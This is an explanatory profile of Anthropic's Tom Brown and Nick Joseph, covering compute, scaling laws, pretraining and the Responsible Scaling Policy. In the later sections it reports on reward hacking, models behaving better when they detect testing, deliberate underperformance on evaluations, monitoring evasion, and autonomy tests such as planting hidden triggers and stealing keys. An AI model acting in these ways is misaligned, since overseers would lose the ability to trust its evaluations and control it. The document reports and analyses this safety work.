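# Tom Brown and Nick Joseph: compute and pretraining at Anthropic

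## From GPT-3 to the founding of Anthropic, 2014 to 2021

Tom Brown and Nick Joseph work at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. Brown is a co-founder and the chief compute officer, responsible for the chips and power its models need. Joseph joined when the company began and heads pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its knowledge. Both came from OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Brown was first author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. Joseph spent eight months at OpenAI, working mostly on models that write code.

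### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that could come next. During pretraining, software runs through a huge body of text, compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. In post-training, developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, until it behaves like a useful assistant. Joseph runs only pretraining, as he explained in May 2024 to the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. He said that pretraining had historically taken "maybe 99% in many cases" of the compute.

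Compute is the amount of arithmetic done to train or run a model, measured in operations. People in the field also use the word for the chips and power that supply it.

Pretraining lowers a score called loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over every token in the text. A perfect predictor would score zero. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

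Scaling laws describe how loss falls as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and found that simple curves fitted the results. For compute, the curve is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their measurements. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. That would take a loss of 2 down to 1.78, and the typical probability on the right token up from 14% to 17%. The next tenfold increase buys another 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The formula assumes that whoever spends the compute divides it well between a bigger model and more text, and here the original advice leaned too far towards bigger models: Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues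 (2022), in the "Chinchilla" paper from DeepMind, found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, and their 70-billion-parameter model beat one four times its size on the same training compute.

In *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*, recorded in August 2020, Brown described the curve's discoverers as physicists looking for a middle way between mathematicians, who prove things, and engineers, who try things. They fitted predictive laws to their measurements without having a theory of why the laws held. Brown compared the result to what economists call a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs will yield. He was struck that the fit held over seven orders of magnitude. Brown is among the paper's authors, but he called his connection to it tangential and described himself as an "end consumer" of its plots.

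### Brown's route to OpenAI

Brown has a master's degree from MIT covering computer science and brain and cognitive sciences, according to The Org's profile *Tom Brown*. He began his career in start-ups. According to InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, a machine-made summary of an interview with him, he was the first employee of Linked Language, then worked at the mobile-advertising firm MoPub, and then co-founded Solid Stage. The Org also lists him as co-founder and technical chief of Grouper, which arranged drinks between two groups of three friends.

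The reason he gives for leaving that world dates from 2014, when friends told him that AI might reach human-level intelligence within their lifetimes, which they took to mean the next 50 years. He told an audience in North Carolina in September 2026 that the idea had sounded crazy to him, but that if it came true it would be "the biggest, most important thing that ever happens to humanity". The headline of the news agency IANS's report on the event, *Friends' AI warning changed Anthropic CEO's career* (2026), mistakenly calls him Anthropic's CEO, a position he has never held.

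Before moving, Brown spent about six months going back and forth between AI and another start-up, he recalled in a filmed conversation among Anthropic's co-founders that the company published in December 2024. He told his advisers in 2016 that he wanted to help with AI safety but was "not great at math". Some replied that he would need to be superb at decision theory, others that nothing dramatic was going to happen in AI anyway. Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), another automated summary of the interview, says he also spent six months studying AI alone, through machine-learning courses, practice projects on the competition site Kaggle and basic mathematics.

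Brown made up his mind after messaging people he knew at OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory. They told him that an engineer could be useful there and could help with safety by doing that work. Most people in the field then saw AI as work for researchers, not engineers. Brown joined in 2016 as one of the first 20 or so employees, and one of his early tasks was to build a software environment in which an AI could play the video game StarCraft. He then moved to Google Brain, Google's AI research group, to work with Ian Goodfellow's team on adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to cause model errors. There he was first author of *Adversarial Patch* (2017), which demonstrated a printable sticker that could make an image classifier output "toaster". He had returned to OpenAI by the time work on GPT-3 started.

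### GPT-3

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and did poorly on most of the tasks OpenAI tried. Brown said in his 2020 talk that its article summaries were compared with three sentences picked at random from the article. The model was interesting because larger versions did better. Scaling up was therefore a bet that loss would keep falling along the curve at sizes nobody had tried, and that lower loss would keep leading to better performance on actual tasks. The scaling-law measurements supported the first assumption, but the second rested on the looser observation that models with lower loss had also done better on the tasks OpenAI had looked at so far.

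Brown was not sure of even the first link, that loss would stay on the curve. Beforehand he put the chance at about 60%, and he remembered the physicists as more confident. A failure would also have been hard to interpret. Joseph later told 80,000 Hours that mistakes in a large training run look just like a limit on scaling, because in both cases the model fails to improve with more compute.

The model that came out, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, had 175 billion parameters. It trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them from a filtered crawl of the web and the rest from other web pages, books and Wikipedia. Those two numbers are enough to estimate the compute. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards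 costs about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all:

6 × (175 × 10⁹ parameters) × (300 × 10⁹ tokens) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" lists the compute used to train GPT-3 as 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations. A single chip doing a hundred trillion operations a second, close to the theoretical peak of the Nvidia chips that OpenAI used, would have needed about a century to train the model.

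The model also would not have fitted on one chip. At two bytes per parameter it occupies 350 gigabytes, and those chips held at most 32. The engineers had to split both the layers of the network and the individual calculations within a layer across many processors, and keep the processors synchronized. This was Brown's part of the project. The paper's contributions section lists him first among seven people who implemented the models, the training infrastructure and the methods for dividing a model between chips, and first among four who ran the pretraining experiments. He also helped to build the tests. The section credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would keep improving, and Ben Mann and Alec Radford with collecting the data. According to Summify's account, Brown was also central to moving the work from Google's TPU chips to GPUs, the type that Nvidia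 makes.

The loss stayed close to the curve. Brown estimated that GPT-3 used about a thousand times as much compute as GPT-2, an increase that the formula predicts would lower the loss by about 29%.

"Few-shot" in the title means that a user writes a handful of worked examples into the prompt, followed by a new case, and the model continues the pattern with no change to its parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64% with no examples and 71% with them. It got about 80% of three-digit additions right, but under 10% of five-digit ones. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it scored 72, while the best system tuned for those tests scored 89. Across 42 benchmarks, larger models benefited more from examples on average, although Brown admitted that averaging such different tests made for "kind of a weird plot". The second link therefore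 held for most tasks, but on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the largest model did no better than guessing.

Brown said GPT-3 was "incredibly expensive and inconvenient" and its architecture was out of date. He also said that nobody could see what was going on inside it, that its confidence was a bad guide to its accuracy, and that it kept the biases of its training data. He expected GPT-4 to share these last three problems, and asked other researchers to work on them as a public good.

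Brown's account of what scaling meant has become firmer since 2020. In 2026 he said that the scaling research had cut the group's estimate of the time until human-level AI from 50 years to under 10, and that this led to the founding of Anthropic. When he was asked a similar question in August 2020, about the next five to ten years, his short answer was that he did not know, though he thought AI would probably reach into every part of life in that time. In the co-founders' conversation he says that he started out expecting slower progress and changed his mind over the years. The group may well have reached the shorter estimate by 2020, but Brown's own statements from that year are more tentative.

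### Joseph's route to OpenAI

Joseph planned to become an economist and work on global poverty. He took an internship at GiveWell, a non-profit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and several people there told him he should worry about superintelligent AI instead. He left thinking they were crazy. But he kept debating people who shared their concern, and by his own account he lost every debate without being quite convinced. After a few years he decided the case was good enough to act on. The decision was easier because an economics doctorate had turned out to be longer and less promising than he had expected.

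His first AI job was at Vicarious, a company that had set out to build general AI but drifted towards robotics. He worked on computer vision, and spent years on locating objects so that a robot could pick them up and drop them in a box. Then 80,000 Hours contacted him and urged him to work on safety directly. He applied to OpenAI's safety team, which he thought was doing the best safety research, but OpenAI turned him down twice. Meanwhile, Vicarious let him spend half his time reading safety papers, and he wrote summaries for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of safety research edited by Rohin Shah.

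OpenAI hired Joseph on the third attempt, in about the spring of 2020, to study how models that write code would progress. He was interested for safety reasons, because he saw a system that can program as a first step towards one that can improve itself. After robotics, the work felt "shockingly easy", because a model trained on code with enough compute could write code. Joseph is a co-author of the 2021 paper on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, but not of the GPT-3 paper.

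### The departure

About eight months after he arrived, the leaders of the safety team resigned, most of them to start Anthropic. The scaling research had developed within that team, which Dario Amodei had started. In their conversation, the co-founders give two reasons for putting it there: good forecasts of AI progress would get people to take safety seriously, and models had to become more capable before researchers could usefully train them on human feedback. This also meant that people who worried about powerful AI were among those doing the most to build it.

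Anthropic's founders say that in 2020, once GPT-3 was finished, they could see where the technology was going and feared they would pass a "point of no return" if they did not act together. Fortune (2025) reports that part of the motive was concern about OpenAI's leadership. One of the group was reluctant, doubting that the world needed another AI laboratory, and argued for a non-profit that would do only safety research. The cost of compute was an obstacle to that plan. Amodei and Brown called the investor Anjney Midha to say they were thinking of starting the company. In an interview published by the venture-capital firm a16z, Midha recalls asking what they needed. Amodei said about "$500", meaning $500 million, but Midha at first thought he meant $500,000 and offered to find it.

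Joseph followed because he shared the leavers' values and had gone to OpenAI for the safety work. He was a very early employee of Anthropic, not "one of the original cofounders", as the podcast's introduction calls him. He says he "went to join Anthropic", and he speaks of Brown as one of the founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, lists Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five others as co-founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, identifies those five as Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. The one doubtful case is Ben Mann, GPT-3's second author. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, quotes a footnote in the filing saying that he is "often referred to as a co-founder" and has been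 with the company since its founding in January 2021, though the filing's other references to co-founders leave him out.

The new company had no code, so everyone was building the software to train models from scratch. Joseph's job was to spread the training of a language model over many GPUs, which Brown had already done for GPT-3. Brown scheduled an eight-hour meeting in which Joseph watched him program. They lived in different time zones, so when Brown stopped, Joseph continued alone as far as he could, and they resumed together the next day. Joseph learned things he would not have thought to ask about, such as how Brown moved around his editor and when he used a debugger. Joseph found that he was best at making the models run faster, which, according to the scaling laws, was as useful as buying more chips.

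## How Joseph's team trains Claude, 2021 to 2026

Pretraining at Anthropic started with a team of about five. By May 2024 Joseph was managing more than 40 people, and he said 60 to 70% of them were stronger in engineering. The early members had to understand the whole system, but later ones specialised, for example in the attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates each token to the ones before it) or in dividing calculations among chips. In *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws* (2025), an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, Joseph said that specialists get more out of each part, but that a team of them finds it harder to make large changes or keep track of the whole system. He said very few people can "own that whole stack", from how a model learns down to how bytes move between machines.

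### Building a training run

The training objective is still the one used for GPT-3, which is to predict the next token with as low a loss as possible. Models such as Google's BERT, which fill in missing words in the middle of a text, were once a serious alternative. Joseph says experiments, rather than theory, settled the choice in favor of next-token prediction. A model that predicts the next word can also write text without further adaptation, which makes it easier to turn into a product. He credits progress since then to "scale and careful science of the basics" more than to new ideas.

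Most of that science happens in small experiments. A researcher codes an idea and tries it on a cheap model, then on more expensive ones if it works. Joseph told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that a simple idea might take a day and a complicated one might take months. Hiring more people helps only up to a point, because researchers can't design some experiments until they understand the result of the previous one.

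The scaling laws can be used to estimate how much compute an idea is worth. Suppose that a change lowers loss by 2% at every size tested. On the 2020 formula, getting the same 2% from extra compute alone would take about 50% more of it, since (1/0.98)^20 is roughly 1.5. People in the field would say that the change has raised "effective compute" by half, because the model does as well as one trained with 50% more compute but without the change. An idea may help small models and then stop helping large ones, so the team tests it at several sizes. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, says these experiments are meant to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a big run. The team rarely has a chance to repeat a big run, and Joseph called the Claude 4 models that people were using in 2025 a "first shot".

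The run itself has to be spread over thousands of chips. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and reads different text. The groups then average the adjustments they have calculated, so that all the copies stay identical. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group, as on an assembly line. Chips at the end of the line have nothing to do until the first results reach them, and those at the start run out of work first. With p stages and m batches of text, the idle share of the time is

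(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With eight stages and eight batches, the chips are idle 47% of the time. With 56 batches, this drops to 11%, but the chips have to keep more intermediate results in memory.

Engineers track the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Raising it from 30% to 40% gives a third more compute from the same hardware, which lowers loss by about 1.4% under the 2020 formula. Anthropic's early team wrote its own software to distribute the work across many machines and its own tools to time it. The team also worked out how its cloud provider had laid out the data centre, because the speed of a run depends on how quickly machines can exchange results.

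Chips also break. A single Nvidia H100 fails about once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, according to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 has a failure every three hours, and a cluster of a million has one every three minutes. The usual remedy is to save the model's state regularly and restart from the last saved copy. If the software saves every ten minutes, a failure wastes about five minutes of work on average, plus the time to restart. Epoch AI concludes that such failures will not stop training runs from growing.

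A fault that doesn't stop the training run is worse than one that does. To save time and memory, chips store numbers with only a few significant digits. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, gives the example of a program that adds 1 to a running total 10,000 times. When the total reaches 1,024, the number format cannot represent 1,025 and rounds it back down. The total stays at 1,024, so the final answer is about a tenth of what it should be. Training involves sums of this kind, because the software adds up many small adjustments.

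A bug like this one can look like the limit to scaling that doubters expect. A small run adds too few numbers for rounding to erase them, so its loss falls on the predicted curve. A large run adds enough for that to happen and learns less than it should. It doesn't crash or produce an error message, so the only symptom is a loss above the curve. To tell the bug from a real limit, someone has to suspect the right calculation, redo it with more digits and check whether the gap closes. Summify's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws*, a machine-made summary of the Y Combinator interview, says that subtle bugs can derail months of training.

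Joseph was less definite about data. Nobody knows how much of the internet is useful for training, or whether new text appears fast enough to keep up with the growth of compute. Models can write training text, which works well for passing a strong model's abilities to a weaker one, but a model trained on its own output may just reinforce its mistakes. The finished model must be cheap enough to serve to customers on a limited number of chips, so the pretraining team designs it with the people who will run it.

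### Bottlenecks, and Claude as a colleague

In 2024 Joseph said that Anthropic had "quite a significant amount" of both compute and data, and that a shortage of people and time was holding it back. A year later he told Y Combinator that people did not realise how "chip-limited" AI research was. Both can be true of a company growing so fast, although hiring would help with the first problem and getting more chips with the second.

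Joseph's estimate that pretraining took perhaps 99% of compute was explicitly about the past, and it is already out of date because reinforcement learning now competes for the same chips. In principle, a company should move compute to whichever stage gains more from an additional hour of chip time, and from 2024 that was often reinforcement learning. Joseph had allowed for this kind of shift in the same 2024 interview, when he said that pretraining on more and more data would not by itself make models superhuman at some tasks.

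AI itself might relieve two of the bottlenecks, people and time. In May 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, joined Anthropic to build a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a frontier model into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research. On the engineering side, Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and a typical engineer adds eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. On one task, speeding up kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip, the speedup Claude achieved rose from about 3 times to 52 times in under a year. Joseph found his own niche at Anthropic in 2021 doing this sort of work. In 2024 he described Claude as good at coding but "still pretty far" from a human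 software engineer.

Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though. The researcher Air Street Press interviewed said the real test was "what changes the counterfactual", meaning what would not have happened without the AI. In 2024, Joseph said that an AI as good as a person at everything would amount to "a company of millions of AI researchers", but that the problems also get harder, and he did not know which effect would be stronger.

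### The loss curve

Frontier companies have usually kept their pretraining losses secret, because competitors could use them to judge the companies' progress. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's. He proposed that companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could better understand and monitor their models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same. Four days later it did, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

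The table shows selected values from the article, as listed in a report on it by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for the finished model.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
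| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
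| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shape of the curve can be compared with OpenAI's. Loss fell by 11% in the 15 months from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then stayed flat for three releases. Between April and November 2026 it fell by another 10%. If the 2020 formula applied here, which is a rough assumption, that second drop would correspond to about an eightfold increase in effective compute.

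OpenAI's curve has a similar bend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did in 2022–2025. OpenAI's figures come from a small set of text from its own codebase, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend may be an artefact of the measurement. Anthropic's curve makes an artefact less likely, because it comes from different models and different data.

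Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms rather than larger training runs. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed on the day of Kaplan's article that most Claude models released in 2026 had each used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. That limit is about 320 times GPT-3's total, and many of the models used much less. Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because the experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning behind better algorithms use so much of it.

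In 2024 Joseph said that at every increase in scale, many people predicted it would be the last to help, and that they kept being wrong. He thought scaling was simply unintuitive, because nobody would educate a child by having it read the entire internet and then decide that it needed to read more. Yet for much of the following year, the pretraining loss of Anthropic's leading releases did not change. Mowshowitz notes that the pretraining of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had barely improved on that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older.

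The law still held, as OpenAI's larger GPT-4.5 reached a lower loss than GPT-4o, 0.876 against 0.904. But GPT-4.5 scored only 137 on the capability index, while o3, which had a loss of 0.902 but far more reinforcement learning, scored 149. Doubters had a point in 2025 when they said that bigger pretraining runs were no longer the best use of money, but those who said that pretraining could bring no further gains were wrong again by spring 2026.

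### Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss

Kaplan's first objection to using loss as a limit also rests on the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that a model's loss usually sets a "lower bound" on what it can do, but not an upper bound.

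He also argues that a company could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, because customers pay for the finished model and not for a low pretraining loss. A company might change how the learning rate declines at the end of a run, or train partly towards some other objective, and recover the ability later through reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z but could still be extremely capable. If the model gives Z almost no chance, its loss is enormous each time a Z appears, so its developer can make the average loss as bad as it likes. They still think that limits on loss would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down.

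The third drawback is safety. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would apply more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models, which Kaplan believes is more dangerous. Reinforcement learning pushes a model hard towards whatever earns reward. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one can teach a model to chase scores at the expense of what its users want. As evidence, he cites misalignment scores from automated audits of four models that went through post-training together. Lower scores are better, and they fall as the pretrained model gets stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

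The evidence covers only four models from one company, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, so its good score may partly come from behaving better when observed. A drawback of lower loss is that models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves human monitors with less to read. Kaplan responds that the AI systems used as monitors will improve too. He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

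### The argument over capabilities work

Joseph went into AI because he worried about it, and his job is to make it more capable. He defends this by arguing that safety researchers need frontier models to work on, and that rivals would not slow down if Anthropic disappeared.

The audit figures somewhat support the first claim, because the comparison required a range of models that included some of the strongest. But researchers can study a model without having trained it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to host independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, who can test the most capable internal systems. This weakens the case for any particular safety-minded researcher to join a pretraining team. The case for a safety-minded company is largely unaffected, because somebody still has to build the models and give evaluators access.

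In 2024, 80,000 Hours asked Joseph whether a strong Claude might push other companies to rush their releases. He agreed that there was some effect but did not know how much, given the commercial pressure that had built up since ChatGPT. That was a fair answer for a company that was mostly catching up, but a company in the lead gives its rivals more to chase. Some people had understood that Anthropic did not mean to take the lead. According to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Dario Amodei gave the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz the impression that the company was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", but it never made this a firm public promise. By late 2026 Fable 5.2 led OpenAI's best released model on Anthropic's index by 179.4 to 176.4, though the Claude models were tested in a more favourable set-up.

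Mowshowitz is among those who object to safety-minded people taking capabilities jobs. Someone who improves pretraining makes AI more powerful sooner, whatever else happens, but the benefit to safety is less certain because it depends on what the company later does with its lead.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. This is close to Joseph's second argument, which Coxon had stopped believing. Coxon thought that recent incidents had made it more realistic for American companies to agree to slow down, and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models. The statement includes no figures, and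 its account of what executives say in private is hard to check, but Coxon had firsthand experience of pretraining at both companies.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and redirect the effort to alignment research and to protecting its model weights from theft. This is far less than the ban Coxon had in mind, and the company already had its strongest model running internally. It also leaves open what rivals would do without Anthropic. OpenAI's offer of common limits, made eight days earlier, is more relevant to that question, though it remains only an offer.

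## Joseph's 2024 defence of the Responsible Scaling Policy and what followed

Amodei presented the six-week delay as a voluntary step. Between September 2023 and February 2026, Anthropic also had a written rule for when it must stop. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company promised not to build more dangerous models until it had safeguards to match. Joseph spent much of his May 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours defending the policy. He began by saying that it was "not my direct role" and that the colleagues who designed it knew the details better. But he had to work under it, and for Claude 3 his team planned the training run around the tests that might stop it.

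### How the first policy worked

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous diseases. Anthropic put Claude 3 at ASL-2, the level for models that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe. Models at ASL-3 would need much tighter security, and experts would have to try to misuse them before release. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but had promised to do so before it trained an ASL-3 model.

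Joseph called the capabilities that Anthropic feared "red lines". One was the ability to help a non-expert make a weapon of mass destruction as easily as an expert could. Others concerned very large cyberattacks and the early skills a model would need to act on its own. Testing for a red line itself would come too late, because a model that had crossed it would already exist. Anthropic therefore tested models on easier tasks, which Joseph called "yellow lines".

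For Claude 3, the biology tests included multiple-choice questions and a trial in which people attempted relevant tasks with either Claude or a search engine. The autonomy tests included inserting an exploit into a popular open-source codebase, training a hidden trigger into another language model, and stealing an access key from a mock-up of Anthropic's service. The testers used a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, since anyone who stole the model could remove that training.

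A model that succeeded about half the time would cross the yellow line. Joseph thought this threshold was cautious, because a model would need far higher reliability to spread while people were trying to stop it. He also said it is often easier to raise a model's score on a task from 10% to 70% than from 0% to 10%, which is a reason to worry about low scores too.

If a model crossed a yellow line, Anthropic could conclude that the test was bad and ask its board to approve a better one. Otherwise it had to put the next level's safeguards in place. If it could not, Joseph said, it should stop training, or keep the model in-house if the only problem was how to release it safely.

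The company also needed a rule for when to test again during training. It chose a fourfold rise in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips:

growth in effective compute = growth in compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

4 = 2 × 2

Using twice as many chips for the same time, with a method that needs half as much compute to reach a given loss, would raise effective compute fourfold and trigger a new round of tests. Neither change would trigger the tests alone. Under the 2020 scaling formula, a fourfold rise in effective compute lowers loss by 6.7%, and engineers can measure loss at every step of a run with little extra compute.

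Anthropic also meant to leave a buffer by setting each yellow line at least a sixfold increase in effective compute below the red line. If a model finished one round of tests just under the yellow line, the next round would come after a fourfold increase, leaving a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, before the red line. That is a difference of about 2% in loss, which a single good idea in pretraining might produce.

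Mowshowitz objected that the buffer was too small. Abilities sometimes improve suddenly, and the tests might understate them. A company that overshot would then have to choose between keeping a dangerous model and deleting one it had paid a great deal to train. Joseph called the size of the buffer a judgement call. He said that the jump from Claude 2 to Claude 3 had been bigger than the buffer, and that nobody really knew how much effective compute lay between the yellow and red lines. This is not very reassuring, because if one generation of models could cross the whole buffer, Anthropic was relying on the tests in the middle of the run to catch a dangerous model.

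In October 2024 the company conceded part of the point in a self-review published with the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and its methods could not predict such a gap with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead and judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving smoothly.

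### Joseph's case, and the objections

Joseph most liked that people could agree on the policy without agreeing about how dangerous AI is. Someone who expects catastrophic abilities next year and someone who never expects them can both accept that the company should take certain precautions if tests show a certain ability, because the sceptic expects never to need them. Joseph admitted that some sceptics still saw no point in the policy, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar ones. He hoped that legislators would learn from these policies. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policies became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

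His other argument was commercial. If a model reached ASL-3 before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could not sell it, so safety staff came under the same pressure as product staff. They had to ask "Did we succeed?" rather than how much they had spent or how hard they had tried. Someone from a safety team asked him about once a week when ASL-3 would arrive. But tying revenue to safeguards also gives everyone who wants the revenue a reason to weaken the policy, and most of the objections concerned this incentive.

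Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that much of the policy's wording was vague, leaving open who decides whether theft of a model is "unlikely" or a risk has risen "substantially". Joseph agreed that the policy relied heavily on good faith. He wanted it to become more concrete, but thought the company would lose credibility if it set a precise rule that turned out to be wrong and then had to change it. Wiblin suggested publishing estimates, such as the annual chance that someone steals the model weights. Joseph found such numbers very useful among colleagues, but feared the public would take them for the result of a calculation.

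Joseph agreed more readily that Anthropic should not evaluate its own work. He said he would "feel more comfortable" with an outside auditor, but that unlike accountancy, an established profession with clear rules, AI did not yet have auditors with the standing to certify that a model could not copy itself across the internet.

Joseph worried most about weak elicitation, meaning that testers might not draw out everything a model can do. "No negative result is final," he said, because a better researcher may succeed the next day. A capable model might also underperform on purpose. He hoped that weaker models would try this first and get caught, but he was not sure.

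The October 2024 review supported what Joseph had said about the ordinary version of the problem. Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated a model was low. It had also finished the latest tests three days after their three-month deadline. Version 2.0 of the policy, issued with the review, extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush.

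Wiblin then asked about promises that nobody knew how to keep. At higher levels, Anthropic would have to protect its models from theft by governments, and it acknowledged in the policy that nobody could yet do this. Wiblin asked whether the company would not surely loosen the policy if months or years went by while less careful rivals moved ahead and the government did nothing. Joseph said that "we should pause" and put every effort into safety and security. If that failed, he said, Anthropic should make the case to governments and other companies that the danger was real. He accepted that Anthropic might fail as a business, but said companies face many risks of failure. He expected others to listen because the evidence would be much clearer by then.

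The policy had a clause that let Anthropic carry on if a competitor without serious safeguards was outpacing it. Joseph described this as a last resort for a future, very high-stakes race to build human-level AI, not something to use because the company was falling behind commercially.

The most common objection from Wiblin's followers on Twitter was that Anthropic could just drop the policy. Joseph replied that the board had formally adopted it, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no financial stake in the company, elected some of the directors and would eventually elect most of them. He said staff were also a check, because he would refuse if someone told him to ignore the policy and train a model, and his team would refuse if he told them to do it. He could not picture anyone persuading the company to skip the policy for one model in order to make money. But if Anthropic changed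 it in a way that "everyone thought was silly and really added risks", he said, people should lose trust in the company.

### ASL-3 in practice

The policy's first big test came on 22 May 2025, a year after the interview, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. Joseph had said a yellow line should work in roughly this way, with safeguards in place before the company was certain it needed them.

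The plans that Anthropic had published the previous October described four layers of protection against misuse. The company would vet customers who had a good reason to want looser restrictions. Other AI models, called classifiers, would check requests and answers as they appeared, and slower monitoring would then examine the conversations more thoroughly. Staff would quickly patch any new way round the safeguards. For security, the plans required more than one person to approve access to model weights and included planting fake weights to catch intruders.

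Anthropic's preparation for the next level was less complete. In March 2025 it had added thresholds for abilities that would require safeguards beyond ASL-3, including the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. This partly fulfilled its promise to define ASL-4 in time.

Anthropic also made the ASL-3 security standard slightly easier to meet. Eight days before the release, version 2.2 changed a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a state. Previously, it had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Anthropic calls this a minor revision, and it may reflect a realistic view of what any company can defend against. But Anthropic made the change just before the standard took effect, and Wiblin had worried about this kind of loosening.

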